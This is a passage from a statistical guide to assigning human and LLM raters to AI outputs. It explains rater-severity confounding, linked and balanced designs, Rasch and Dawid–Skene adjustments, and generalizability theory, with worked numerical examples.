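An assignment design is a plan for which rater labels which items. With a bad design, a strict rater can make a good model look worse than it is, and collecting more labels won't fix this.

Suppose that models X and Y are equally good, but rater A scores every reply one point lower than rater B. Researchers call a steady tendency like A's severity. A labels 80% of X's replies and 20% of Y's, and B labels the rest. If B's scores average 4 for both models, then

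X's average = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2

Y's average = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8

Y appears 0.6 points better. Statisticians call this confounding, because the averages mix a difference between raters with a difference between models. Collecting ten times as many labels with the same split would make the estimate more precise but no less wrong. An analyst could correct for this by comparing the models within each rater's labels, where the gap disappears. If A had labelled all of X's replies and B all of Y's, no analysis of the scores could show whether a low average came from a strict rater or a bad model.

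Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (2026) that differences in rater strictness can be mistaken for differences between systems. Even experienced raters differ enough to cause this mistake. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional raters marked errors in machine translations, and each rater labelled about the same number of segments from every system. The raters' average scores still differed from the overall mean by up to 20% for English–German and 30% for Chinese–English. Because every rater had about the same mix of systems, the strict raters lowered all the systems' scores about equally.

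### What each design costs

| Design | Labels for N items | Agreement it can measure | Severity it can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater labels everything | N × number of raters | Every pair of raters | All raters |
| Separate piles | N | None | All raters, but only if the piles are random samples |
| Fixed pairs | 2N | Within each pair | Within each pair |
| Rotating pairs | 2N | Every pair | All raters |
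| Balanced incomplete blocks | N × raters per item | Every pair, equally well | All raters |
| First come, first served | N × raters per item | Pairs that happen to overlap | Raters whom shared items happen to connect |

Having every rater label every output is the easiest design to analyse, and it is practical with two raters. In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), two volunteers each scored all 528 items, three replies to each of 176 situations. Each extra rater adds another full set of labels. In an example from Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, a guide for people who run exams, 12 judges each score three essays by each of 32 candidates, for a total of 1,152 scores.

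The guide also describes a plan that needs only 96 ratings. One judge scores each essay, but each candidate's three essays go to three different judges, so the judges can be compared through the candidates they share. This works only if each candidate writes about equally well each time, apart from differences between the topics. A team could compare raters of AI outputs in a similar way by giving every rater some replies from each model.

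Separate piles need just as few labels, but they have no shared items for measuring agreement. If the piles are random, a team can still compare raters' severity, because the replies in each pile should be about equally good on average. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency*, describe an earlier study that used this method to identify a strict examiner in a British medical exam. Only 46.3% of that examiner's 367 candidates passed, compared with 66.0% of the other candidates. If candidates were assigned to examiners at random, as the study assumed, a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck.

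When raters label separate piles, one candidate or model can be assigned an unusual rater. *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation* (Hombo, Donoghue and Thayer, 2001) found that such designs gave biased results for examinees judged by the most extreme raters. Spiral designs, which rotate the raters, were surprisingly robust.

### Four raters and 600 replies

Suppose four raters, A to D, label 600 replies, with two raters per reply and 300 replies per rater. If the pairs rotate evenly, each of the six possible pairs shares 100 replies. If the pairs are fixed, A and B share 300 replies, and C and D share the other 300.

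If the fixed pairs produce average scores of 3.0 for A, 3.5 for B, 3.5 for C and 4.0 for D, then B is half a point more lenient than A, and D is half a point more lenient than C. But C may have given higher scores than A because C is more lenient or because the replies C rated were better. The labels fit both explanations equally well, since no reply has scores from both pairs. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* warns that software may still print a severity for every rater, but that the figures for unconnected groups aren't comparable.

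A linked design avoids this by connecting every pair of raters through shared items, either directly or through other raters. The table shows the standard error of the estimated difference in severity between two raters, assuming that the gap between their scores varies from reply to reply with a standard deviation of one point.

| Assignment of the 600 replies | Labels | A compared with B | A compared with C |
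|---|---|---|---|
| All four raters label everything | 2,400 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Rotating pairs, 100 replies each | 1,200 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Ring (A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A), 150 each | 1,200 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Fixed pairs, 300 each | 1,200 | 0.06 | No estimate |
| Fixed pairs, but B and C share 20 replies | 1,200 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

In the rotating design, the standard error of the difference in severity between A and B would be 0.10 if it were estimated only from the 100 replies they share. Comparing both of them with C and D as well reduces it to 0.07. Fixed pairs are slightly better for comparing partners, but they can't be used to compare raters from different pairs. Adding twenty bridging replies makes those comparisons possible, but the standard error of 0.23 is too large to detect most differences in severity.

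Randomly dividing the replies between the fixed pairs would help more than the bridge. If reply quality has a standard deviation of one point, the difference between A's and C's averages would estimate their difference in severity with a standard error of about 0.10. This requires a random split, so it wouldn't work if C and D had received the following week's replies.

Exams have the same problem when examiners work in different cities. McManus and colleagues describe examiners A to D working together at one centre and E to H at another. Nobody can compare the two groups until, say, E examines alongside A at the other centre. Labelling teams can move raters around more easily. Winsteps recommends running the analysis on made-up data before labelling starts, to find missing links, and again during labelling, when the team can still switch some raters between groups.

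A team that knows how strict or lenient each rater is can also use that information to choose pairs. McManus and colleagues suggest pairing strict examiners with lenient ones so that the average of their raw marks is fair. If two raters score half a point too low and two score half a point too high, pairing like with like makes each reply's average wrong by half a point, while pairing opposites cancels the error. Opposite pairs will have lower raw agreement, even though their averages are better.

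### Balanced blocks and larger teams

A balanced incomplete block design extends rotating pairs to more raters per item. Every rater labels the same number of items, and every pair of raters shares the same number. With N items, R raters and k raters per item,

labels per rater = N × k / R

shared items per pair = N × k(k − 1) / (R(R − 1))

Riley and colleagues collected English–German machine translation ratings using a simple rotation that came close to giving every pair of raters the same number of shared document sets. Seven raters worked in groups of three on seven sets of documents. The groups were ABC, BCD, CDE, DEF, EFG, FGA and GAB. Every rater is linked to every other, directly or through other raters, but A and B share two sets, A and C share one, and A and D share none. The groups ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB and GAC would have taken the same work and given every pair exactly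 one set in common.

For English–Chinese, three raters took one half of the documents and three others took the rest. The two groups shared no documents that could be used to compare how strictly they rated. This hardly affected the ranking of the systems, because each group rated every system's translations of its documents, so a strict group would have lowered all 13 systems' scores together. Shared documents matter more when a developer uses the individual scores, for example to train a model or to block replies that score below 3.

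Balanced blocks become impractical with a large crowd. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) describes 428 people who compared pairs of AI-generated interfaces, with three people per comparison. A crowd that size contains 91,378 pairs of raters, so it would take more than 30,000 comparisons for every pair to share even one. The study's Fleiss' kappa of 0.525 therefore describes the crowd as a whole and gives little information about any one rater.

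A ring requires much less labelling, but it compares raters less precisely the farther apart they are. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, a study of music rather than AI outputs, used a ring of 99 people. Each rated four pieces, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. This links everyone, but raters on opposite sides of the ring are connected only through about 49 others. With one score per piece and the same variation as in the four-rater example, the standard error of the difference between them would be 3.5 points. The study asked several questions about each piece, which would help, but probably not enough to compare distant raters well.

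Alternatively, every rater can label the same small set of outputs. *Strengthening the Ties That Bind* tried this in an English speaking test by having all raters score six benchmark recordings as well as their usual work. If 99 raters each scored six common items, with the same variation, the standard error for comparing any two of them would be 0.41. This would take 594 labels, compared with 396 for the ring. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a much larger project, in which 11,143 people labelled social media comments for hate speech. The scale was based on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 labels.

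*Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) recommends having all raters score a common set of items when most items will get only one rating. When two raters score every item, it found little difference between pairing each rater with many others and pairing each with only two, though standard errors were slightly smaller with two. Those errors are for individual raters and examinees, and may not reflect the uncertainty in comparing two raters at opposite ends of a long chain of pairings.

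There is no general rule for how many links are enough. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, notes that a widely cited minimum of five common raters and five common tasks for connecting two exams was given without justification.

### Several replies to one prompt

Teams often collect several replies to a prompt, from different models or from repeated runs of one model. They can give all the replies to one rater or divide them among several.

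Riley and colleagues tested both approaches in simulated studies of machine translation. For English–German, giving one rater every system's translation of a document roughly doubled the chance that a repeat study would produce the same ranking, compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from each system, but of different documents, also helped a great deal, though usually less. Equal numbers cancel out a rater's general severity, but not a dislike of, say, informal language in news reports, which affects some documents more than others.

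To illustrate the trade-off with a simple model, suppose that five independent sources contribute to the variance of a score: the prompt (0.3), real differences between replies to the same prompt (0.3), the rater's severity (0.1), the rater's reaction to that particular prompt (0.2) and random noise (0.2). The team has 200 prompts and a large pool of raters, so each rater labels only one prompt or one reply.

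| | One rater for all replies to a prompt | A different rater for each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference between two models | 0.071 | 0.089 |
| Standard error of one model's average, with four replies per prompt | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Correlation between two sets of labels on single scores | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Correlation between two sets of labels on the gap between two replies | 0.60 | 0.38 |

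When a single rater labels both models' replies to a prompt, the rater's severity and reaction to the prompt affect both equally and cancel out of the comparison. Using different raters would need 60% more prompts to match that precision. But if the team wants one model's average score, those same errors shift the scores of all four replies together. Labelling the extra replies doesn't average the errors out, but spreading the replies over four raters does.

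Whether the same rater scores both replies also affects agreement figures. Two people who each score both replies will agree fairly well on how much better one is. If four different people supply those scores, each measured gap also includes the difference between two raters, so the two gaps agree less well. Agreement on single scores is the same under both designs, so a team that reports only that figure could miss the advantage, for comparisons, of having one rater score both replies.

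An analyst who treated the 800 labels as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.037 for the model's average under either design, which is too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, and the same method works for replies to one prompt:

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here n is the number of labels, s̄ is their average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different labels from the same prompt. If labels for a prompt tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the error grows. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that intervals based on this method can fail with fewer than a few hundred data points.

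*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a paired formula for the standard error when two models answer the same questions. The analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, then divides the standard deviation of those differences by √n, where n is the number of questions. The subtraction removes whatever the two scores have in common. This formula doesn't account for a rater who labels many prompts, so the analyst must also group labels by rater when the pool of raters is small.

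The same correlation can harm training. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine replies to a prompt, which gives as many as 36 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, so they kept each prompt's comparisons together as a single training example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that averaging over each prompt's comparisons also stops a prompt with nine replies from counting six times as much as one with four.

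The same rater may judge two outputs inconsistently, especially when they are shown separately. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professionals mark errors in translations shown both one at a time and side by side. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, raters marked it in the same place in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For English–German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%.

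Agreement between raters on which translation was better also rose, from an alpha of 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese–English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English–German. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since the same people rated the same translations in every format. Still, a team comparing models should probably show a rater the models' replies together, in random order, instead of scattering them through the rater's queue.

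### First come, first served

Many platforms give the next item to whoever is free. Nobody waits for a particular colleague, and a rater who quits doesn't leave a hole in the plan. The resulting overlap between raters is accidental, however, and the fastest people do most of the work. If four raters supply 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the labels, the average is about as exposed to their individual severities as if only 2.4 equally busy people had done the job. (The number is one divided by the sum of the squared shares.)

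When raters take work from a queue, differences between raters can be mistaken for differences between models. If a team uploads model X's replies in the morning and model Y's in the evening, different people may label them. Shuffling the models' replies together before labelling starts prevents this, and all the replies to a prompt can be offered as one task so that the same person labels them all. The team can also limit how much any one person labels.

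The evidence for equal workloads is mixed. In Riley and colleagues' simulations, equal workloads gave more stable rankings for English–German, but very unequal workloads did better for English–Chinese. The English–Chinese raters agreed less about single documents but more about the overall ranking, so rankings that relied heavily on a few raters varied little from study to study.

The simulation's design may explain part of the English–Chinese result. In the most unequal studies, one of three raters labelled each half of the documents, so a repeat study had a one-in-nine chance of assigning both halves to the same raters as before and getting identical labels. A ranking can also be stable because it repeatedly reflects one rater's preferences. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the differences between raters.

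### Experts and self-chosen tasks

Some items need a rater with particular knowledge. *Beyond Facts* (2025) used five paid students to judge answers on a wide range of topics. It acknowledges that no single person was likely to know them all, so the researchers relied on majority votes and online research. Voting is a weak substitute for expertise. If each student is right 60% of the time on a yes/no question and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right only 68% of the time. A single expert who is right 85% of the time would be more accurate with a fifth as many labels, though each label would probably cost more.

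Assigning experts only to their own subjects leaves the groups with no items in common. If lawyers label only legal replies and doctors only medical ones, a low average score for legal replies may mean that the model is bad at law or that the lawyers are strict. The team can still compare two models within each subject if the same experts judge both. To compare subjects, it needs some items that both groups can judge competently, such as replies about medical negligence, and has to assume that each group is as strict on its other items as on the shared ones.

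When the most experienced raters get the hardest cases, their raw averages make them look stricter than they are. In the exam that McManus and colleagues studied, for example, the most experienced British examiners also worked at overseas centres, where fewer candidates passed. A senior rater who handles escalated chatbot replies could get an undeserved reputation for harshness in the same way.

When raters choose their own tasks, as Project Lily's contractors can to some extent, their choices introduce unplanned confounding. Someone who finds violent stories upsetting may skip them, leaving the labels to people who mind them less. Suppose that 30% of raters are sensitive to such stories and would reject 60% of them, while the others would reject 20%. The whole pool would reject 32%. If half the sensitive raters skip the task, the rejection rate falls to 27% solely because the mix of raters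 has changed.

Counting each remaining sensitive rater's label twice would restore the 32%. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) develops a more elaborate correction for raters who opt out and for pools that don't resemble the people a developer cares about. A doubly robust estimate combines such weights with predicted ratings, and in principle it is correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Both the weights and the predictions depend on recording the relevant characteristics. If the team knows raters' ages but not whether violence upsets them, it may have nothing useful to weight by. Assigning tasks at random and recording every refusal gives the analyst a much better starting point.

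### Raters with different backgrounds and languages

The 428 people who compared AI-generated interfaces were all native English speakers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree and a job. Their preferences may be a poor guide to those of a teenager in Brazil. Adding a second pool helps only if the team controls which pool labels which outputs. Suppose that 60% of one pool prefers model X to model Y, and 40% of the other does. If the developer's users are split evenly between the two groups, the models are tied among users, but X wins 56% of the time in the labels if the first pool supplies 80% of them.

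The team should therefore give both pools outputs from the same prompts and models, and report each pool's results separately before combining them. The combined result should weight each pool by the share of intended users it represents, not by the number of labels it supplied.

Readers of published research often can't check for such problems. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers in which people evaluated longer AI-written texts. Of these papers, 29% gave no demographic information about the raters and 65% didn't report which platform the raters came from. Among the papers that gave details about their raters, half used people described as domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors.

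Teams usually need separate raters for each language, because few people can judge replies in both English and Yoruba, for example. A higher rate of harmful labels in one language may then reflect stricter raters. Bilingual raters who label some replies in both languages can help the team compare how strict the two groups are. Translating a set of replies for both groups to label is easier to arrange, but a translated insult may be milder or harsher than the original, so some of the apparent difference in strictness could come from the translation.

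## Adjusting scores for strict, lenient and unreliable raters

Even a good assignment design gives some replies to strict raters and others to lenient ones. The simplest correction is to shift each rater's scores so that all raters have the same average. If one rater averages 3.2 and the rest of the team 3.8, the analyst adds 0.6 to the first rater's scores. This works only if each rater gets a random share of the replies. Otherwise, the correction can make bad replies look ordinary.

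The many-facet Rasch model uses items scored by several raters to estimate how strict each rater is. Dawid and Skene's model estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. Generalizability theory estimates how much differences between raters affect the scores.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam researchers have used this model since John Linacre set it out in 1989. It gives every reply a quality (θ), every criterion a difficulty (δ) and every rater a severity (ρ), all on one scale. For the choice between a score of k and the score just below it,

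log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

where P_k is the probability of score k, and τ_k is a threshold that shows how hard it is to get from one score to the next. The units are called logits.

A pass/fail label has only one threshold, which the analyst can set to zero:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ − ρ))

Suppose a reply's quality is 2 and the criterion's difficulty is 1. A rater of average severity, 0, passes the reply with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. A rater who is one unit stricter passes it 50% of the time. Strictness matters most for borderline replies. For an excellent reply with a quality of 5, the same extra unit of severity lowers the chance of a pass only from 98% to 95%.

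Software finds the values that make the actual scores most probable. With two raters and a pass/fail label, an analyst can do this by hand. Suppose A fails 27 replies that B passes, and B fails 10 that A passes. Under the model, the ratio of these two counts should be about e^(ρ_A − ρ_B), however good or bad the replies are. A is therefore stricter by log(27/10), or about 1 logit. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 1.7, because the estimate uses only the 37 disagreements.

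Only the difference between a reply's quality and a rater's severity affects the predicted probabilities. If the analyst adds 1 to every reply's quality and 1 to every rater's severity, the probabilities stay the same. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero point, usually by setting the average severity to zero. The model also needs a linked design, because without one each unconnected group of raters has its own zero point.

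Thresholds can also vary by rater, to account for people who avoid extreme scores. If a reply's quality exactly balances the criterion's difficulty and the rater's severity, a rater with thresholds of −1 and 1 on a three-point scale gives it the middle score 58% of the time. A rater with thresholds of −2 and 2 does so 79% of the time.

The thresholds also show whether raters use the scale as its designers intended. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to nine LLMs' ratings of human-written social media comments. On questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation, the thresholds were out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean a more hateful comment. Alpha among the LLMs was still 0.758 for the violence question, so an analyst who checked only agreement would have kept all five answer options.

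### OpenAI's summaries, analysed again

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for research on training models to summarise. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of various models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. The dataset has 6,312 ratings, but only 371 summaries had scores from two or more people.

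On those 371, quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Raters gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time and differed by more than one point 22.6% of the time. Most raters gave many sevens, which helps explain why kappa was low. Raters 4, 10 and 12 gave lower scores, and the model estimated that they were relatively strict. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale.

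T5 had the highest average score, followed by a model trained on summaries of similar news articles and then one trained with human feedback. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other model and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to rater effects, and note that the severe Rater 10 was among those who scored the larger of these two models. They conclude that the raw scores misrepresent how the models compare.

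The study is good evidence that these raters differed in strictness, but the new ranking is much less certain. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every source's average by about the same amount. Part of the change in ranking also appeared without any adjustment for raters, since the larger human-feedback model moved from third place to second when the researchers used a similar statistical model that left out rater severity.

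A more serious problem is that the researchers fitted the model separately to each of the 19 sources, because they couldn't get estimates from a joint model that included source as a variable. Each fit needs its own zero point. If zero is the average severity of the people who scored that source, the adjustment doesn't make up for a source having unusually strict raters, which is its purpose. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers put the 19 sets of estimates on one scale.

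Splitting the data also meant that many estimates relied on few labels. A rater's estimated severity varied between sources, either because the estimates were noisy or because the rater really was harder on some models. The researchers acknowledge the noise and call their results a proof of concept. They give no margins of error for the new ranking, and there is no independent measure of quality to show which ranking is right. A developer could reasonably use this analysis to decide which raters to retrain, but it isn't strong enough evidence for choosing a model.

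### Checking a changed ranking

Adjusting scores will change some rankings by chance. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested for this with 12 LLM judges marking 2,377 student essays. The judges differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by their agreement with human scores, before and after adjusting for severity. The largest reversal was 0.029, below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance.

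Adjustment was much more useful for the scores themselves. Sunkavalli corrected each judge's scores using essays that humans had already scored, and 30 to 100 of these essays were enough to remove most of the error this method could correct. In the worst case, the correction cut the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. It didn't help where a judge and the human raters disagreed about particular essays.

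Analysts can study this remaining disagreement by comparing each score with the one the Rasch model predicts. If the model predicts a 4.2 and the rater gives a 2, the residual is −2.2. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,600 machine-written summaries, using one model for eight human raters and another for 17 LLM judges. The human and LLM quality estimates correlated at 0.37. The average size of the residuals, which shows where scores were hardest to predict, correlated at only 0.15. Human scores were less predictable on coherence, and LLM scores on whether a summary was consistent with its source.

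The choice of human raters made a bigger difference. With only the seven larger LLMs included, the rank correlation between human and LLM quality estimates was 0.41. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers also dropped the five crowdworkers and kept the three experts. The Rasch model already allowed for differences in severity, so strictness alone doesn't explain the gap. More likely, the experts and crowdworkers were judging different things, as Narayanan's comparison also suggests. A model that assumes each summary has a single level of quality can't account for that difference.

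### Severity that changes

The standard Rasch model assumes that a rater's severity stays the same from the first item to the last. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, lets it change each day:

severity today = severity yesterday + a random change

The typical size of the change differs between raters. The model assigns higher probability to small changes, so data from the days on either side can improve the estimate for a day with few labels.

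Uto tested the model on 134 student essays, which ten people scored over four days in separate random orders. Five more people scored the essays but were told to behave oddly. One was told to become stricter each day, and the model estimated that person's severity on the four days as −1.19, −1.06, 0.08 and 0.32. Most of the ten ordinary raters hardly changed. The one who changed most went from −0.58 on the first day to −0.94 on the second and −0.56 on the third.

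In simulations, estimates were less accurate when fewer raters scored each essay. The typical error in estimating a rater's severity on a given day was 0.17 when every rater scored every essay, 0.25 with three raters per essay and 0.28 with two. Treating each day separately raised these errors to 0.24, 0.34 and 0.40. Having fewer raters reduced the accuracy of essay quality estimates more. Their typical error rose from 0.32 with all raters to 0.55 with two per essay, on a scale where quality has a standard deviation of 1.

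Daily estimates may not reveal drift that all the raters share. To detect it, the team still has to shuffle the backlog beforehand or include some old replies in each batch.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, go further and let severity depend on the item the rater has just judged. For rater r,

average extra severity = c_r × quality of the previous item

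A positive c_r means contrast, and a negative one means assimilation. The model also allows for raters becoming better or worse at telling items apart as they rate more items.

The researchers tested the model on smells, not AI outputs, using data from 100 people who had each rated ten odours at home for qualities such as pleasantness and familiarity. The participants' ability to distinguish the odours improved with practice, from 0.86 on the model's scale for the first odour to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth. But with only nine transitions between odours per person, the estimates of carry-over from one odour to the next were too uncertain to be useful. Some were above 1 in absolute value, which would be a huge effect, yet their intervals included zero.

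Adding order effects also barely improved the model's predictions. On an index where lower is better, allowing for each person's reactions to particular odours, and for odours rated unusually high or low on one question, improved the score from 11,159 to 9,660. Adding order effects lowered it only to 9,646. For a labelling team, shuffling the queue is easier and safer than trying to correct each label for order afterwards.

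### Weighting votes by each rater's mistakes

Many labels are categories, and a rater may be strict about one but careless about another. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method that gives each rater a table of error rates. They developed it for medical records, where several doctors may have noted different answers from the same patient. With two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", the table reduces to sensitivity, the share of unsafe replies that the rater flags, and specificity, the share of safe replies that the rater passes.

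Suppose that 20% of replies are unsafe. Rater A, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, calls a reply unsafe. Raters B and C, who each have a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95%, call it safe. The model multiplies the share of replies in each category by the probability of each rater's label:

unsafe: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0882

safe: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0722

The chance that the reply is unsafe is 0.0882 / (0.0882 + 0.0722), or 55%, although the majority called it safe. B and C each miss 70% of unsafe replies, so a "safe" from either of them is weak evidence. If only 10% of replies were unsafe, the chance would fall to 35%. A chance as close to even as 55% is a good reason to send the reply to adjudication.

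Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, explain which raters the method can use. A rater who flags too many replies may disagree with everyone and still be informative, because the model can correct for this tendency. A rater who says "safe" 90% of the time, regardless of the reply, provides no information, so the model ignores their labels. The model can also reverse the labels of a rater who is always wrong, unless there are too many such raters to tell who is right.

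The method doesn't need an answer key, because the error rates affect how often each pair of raters agrees. In the simplest case, each rater is equally accurate on safe and unsafe replies and makes mistakes independently. For raters A and B, with accuracies a and b, let

s_AB = 2 × (agreement between A and B) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

With a third rater, C, the other two accuracies cancel out:

(2a − 1)² = s_AB × s_AC / s_BC

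If A and B agree on 86% of replies, A and C on 59%, and B and C on 58%, the right-hand side is 0.72 × 0.18 / 0.16, or 0.81. Then 2a − 1 is 0.9, so A is 95% accurate. The same calculation gives 90% for B and 60% for C, assuming the raters do better than chance.

The full method is needed when sensitivity and specificity differ, or when there are more than two labels. It works in a loop:

1. Start with a rough probability for each reply's true label, such as its share of the votes.
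2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each label is and how often each rater makes each mistake.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probabilities for each reply, as in the example above.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

One weakness is that the model treats all replies with the same true label as equally hard. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) contrasts it with GLAD, a model that gives each reply a difficulty and each rater a single skill level. GLAD suits a queue with some very hard replies, but it can't represent a rater who is good at recognising safe replies but bad at recognising unsafe ones.

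Both are a poor fit for scores that represent degrees of quality. *AGORA* (2026) analyses Dawid and Skene's method when quality is continuous, and finds that it doesn't always beat a plain average of the scores, even with very many items.

### How much there is to adjust

Before adjusting anything, a team can use generalizability theory to find out how much of the variation in scores comes from strict and lenient raters. When every rater scores every reply, each score is the sum of four parts:

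score = overall average + reply effect + rater effect + remainder

The remainder includes random noise and each rater's reactions to particular replies. An analyst estimates the variance of each part from a two-way table of scores. In the earlier example of two raters who scored the same replies 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, the variance is 1 for replies, 0.5 for raters and 0 for the remainder. Replies account for 1/1.5, or 0.67, of the total, which equals the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation calculated earlier.

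The theory then predicts how reliable the scores would be under other plans. Suppose the variances are 0.5 for replies, 0.2 for raters and 0.3 for the remainder. With k raters per reply, the reliability is

severity removed: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3/k)

severity left in: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2/k + 0.3/k)

| Raters per reply | Severity left in | Severity removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
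| 3 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

If different people score each reply, differences in the raters' severity affect the ranking of the replies, so the first column of results applies. The second column shows the best result that a severity adjustment could achieve. Here, adding a second rater helps more than perfectly adjusting the first one's scores, though it doubles the work. If the same people score all the replies, severity doesn't affect the ranking, and the second column applies without any adjustment.

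Adjusting scores helps some projects much more than others. Differences in severity made up 16.7% of the variation among Sunkavalli's LLM judges. In HealthBench, differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation, so correcting for strict physicians would hardly improve the labels.

The theory can also include other sources of variation, such as different tasks or occasions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) looked at tasks and raters together in a writing test. With two tasks and two raters, reliability was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. Adding a second rater improved reliability more than adding any later one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses the same approach to plan automated evaluations, choosing between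 more items, prompt wordings and repeated runs.

The analyst must also decide which raters the results should apply to. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using LLMs to rate language learners, points out that repeated runs of one model with one prompt show only how reliable that combination is. Similarly, a team that treats its three regular contractors as the only raters who matter will count their individual tastes as part of a reply's quality. Its reliability figure will be higher, but may not hold if one of the contractors leaves.

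### When adjustment makes scores worse

A severity estimate based on few labels can add more error than it removes. Suppose raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and, after allowing for severity, each rater's scores vary around the right value with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows the typical error that severity leaves in a rater's scores, assuming other raters have already established how good the replies are.

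| Replies used to estimate severity | No adjustment | Full adjustment | Partial adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

With only five replies per rater, full adjustment makes the scores worse. Partial adjustment shrinks each rater's estimate towards the average, by 69% with five replies but only 10% with 100. It's safer for a large crowd in which many people do little work.

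In the three-rater example, 100 shared replies could be too few. B and C could easily agree on 55% of them by chance instead of 58%, and the formula would then put A's accuracy above 100%. Dawid and Skene's method needs even more labels per person, because five categories require 20 error rates for each rater. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested six models on four language-labelling datasets. In each dataset, at least half of the contributors had labelled 20 items or fewer. They found that models with separate estimates for each rater can overfit, treating noise as a rater's habits. One remedy is a version of Dawid and Skene's model that pulls each rater's error rates towards those of the group.

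More labels won't help if raters share a bias. If everyone is too lenient by the same amount, the Rasch model's estimates of reply quality will be too high. Dawid and Skene's model can do worse, because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose B and C follow the same mistaken rule and always give the same label. Then s_BC is 1, s_AB equals s_AC, and the formula gives both B and C an accuracy of 100%. Rater A, who may be the only one applying the rubric correctly, gets a lower accuracy for disagreeing with them.

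The best measurements of shared mistakes among raters come from LLM judges, which often have similar training. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges made such similar mistakes that together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent mistakes would have produced less than one such item. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three judges, two of which share mistakes, where Dawid and Skene's approach picks the wrong label even when it starts with each judge's correct error rates.

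Some newer methods drop the assumption of independence. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) narrows the answer only to a range, which is all the data then allow. *JABER* (2026) allows for the possibility that judges agree because of a shared bias while it collects more labels. For human raters, the most direct check is a set of gold items whose answers come from outside the team.

### Does adjustment erase real differences of opinion?

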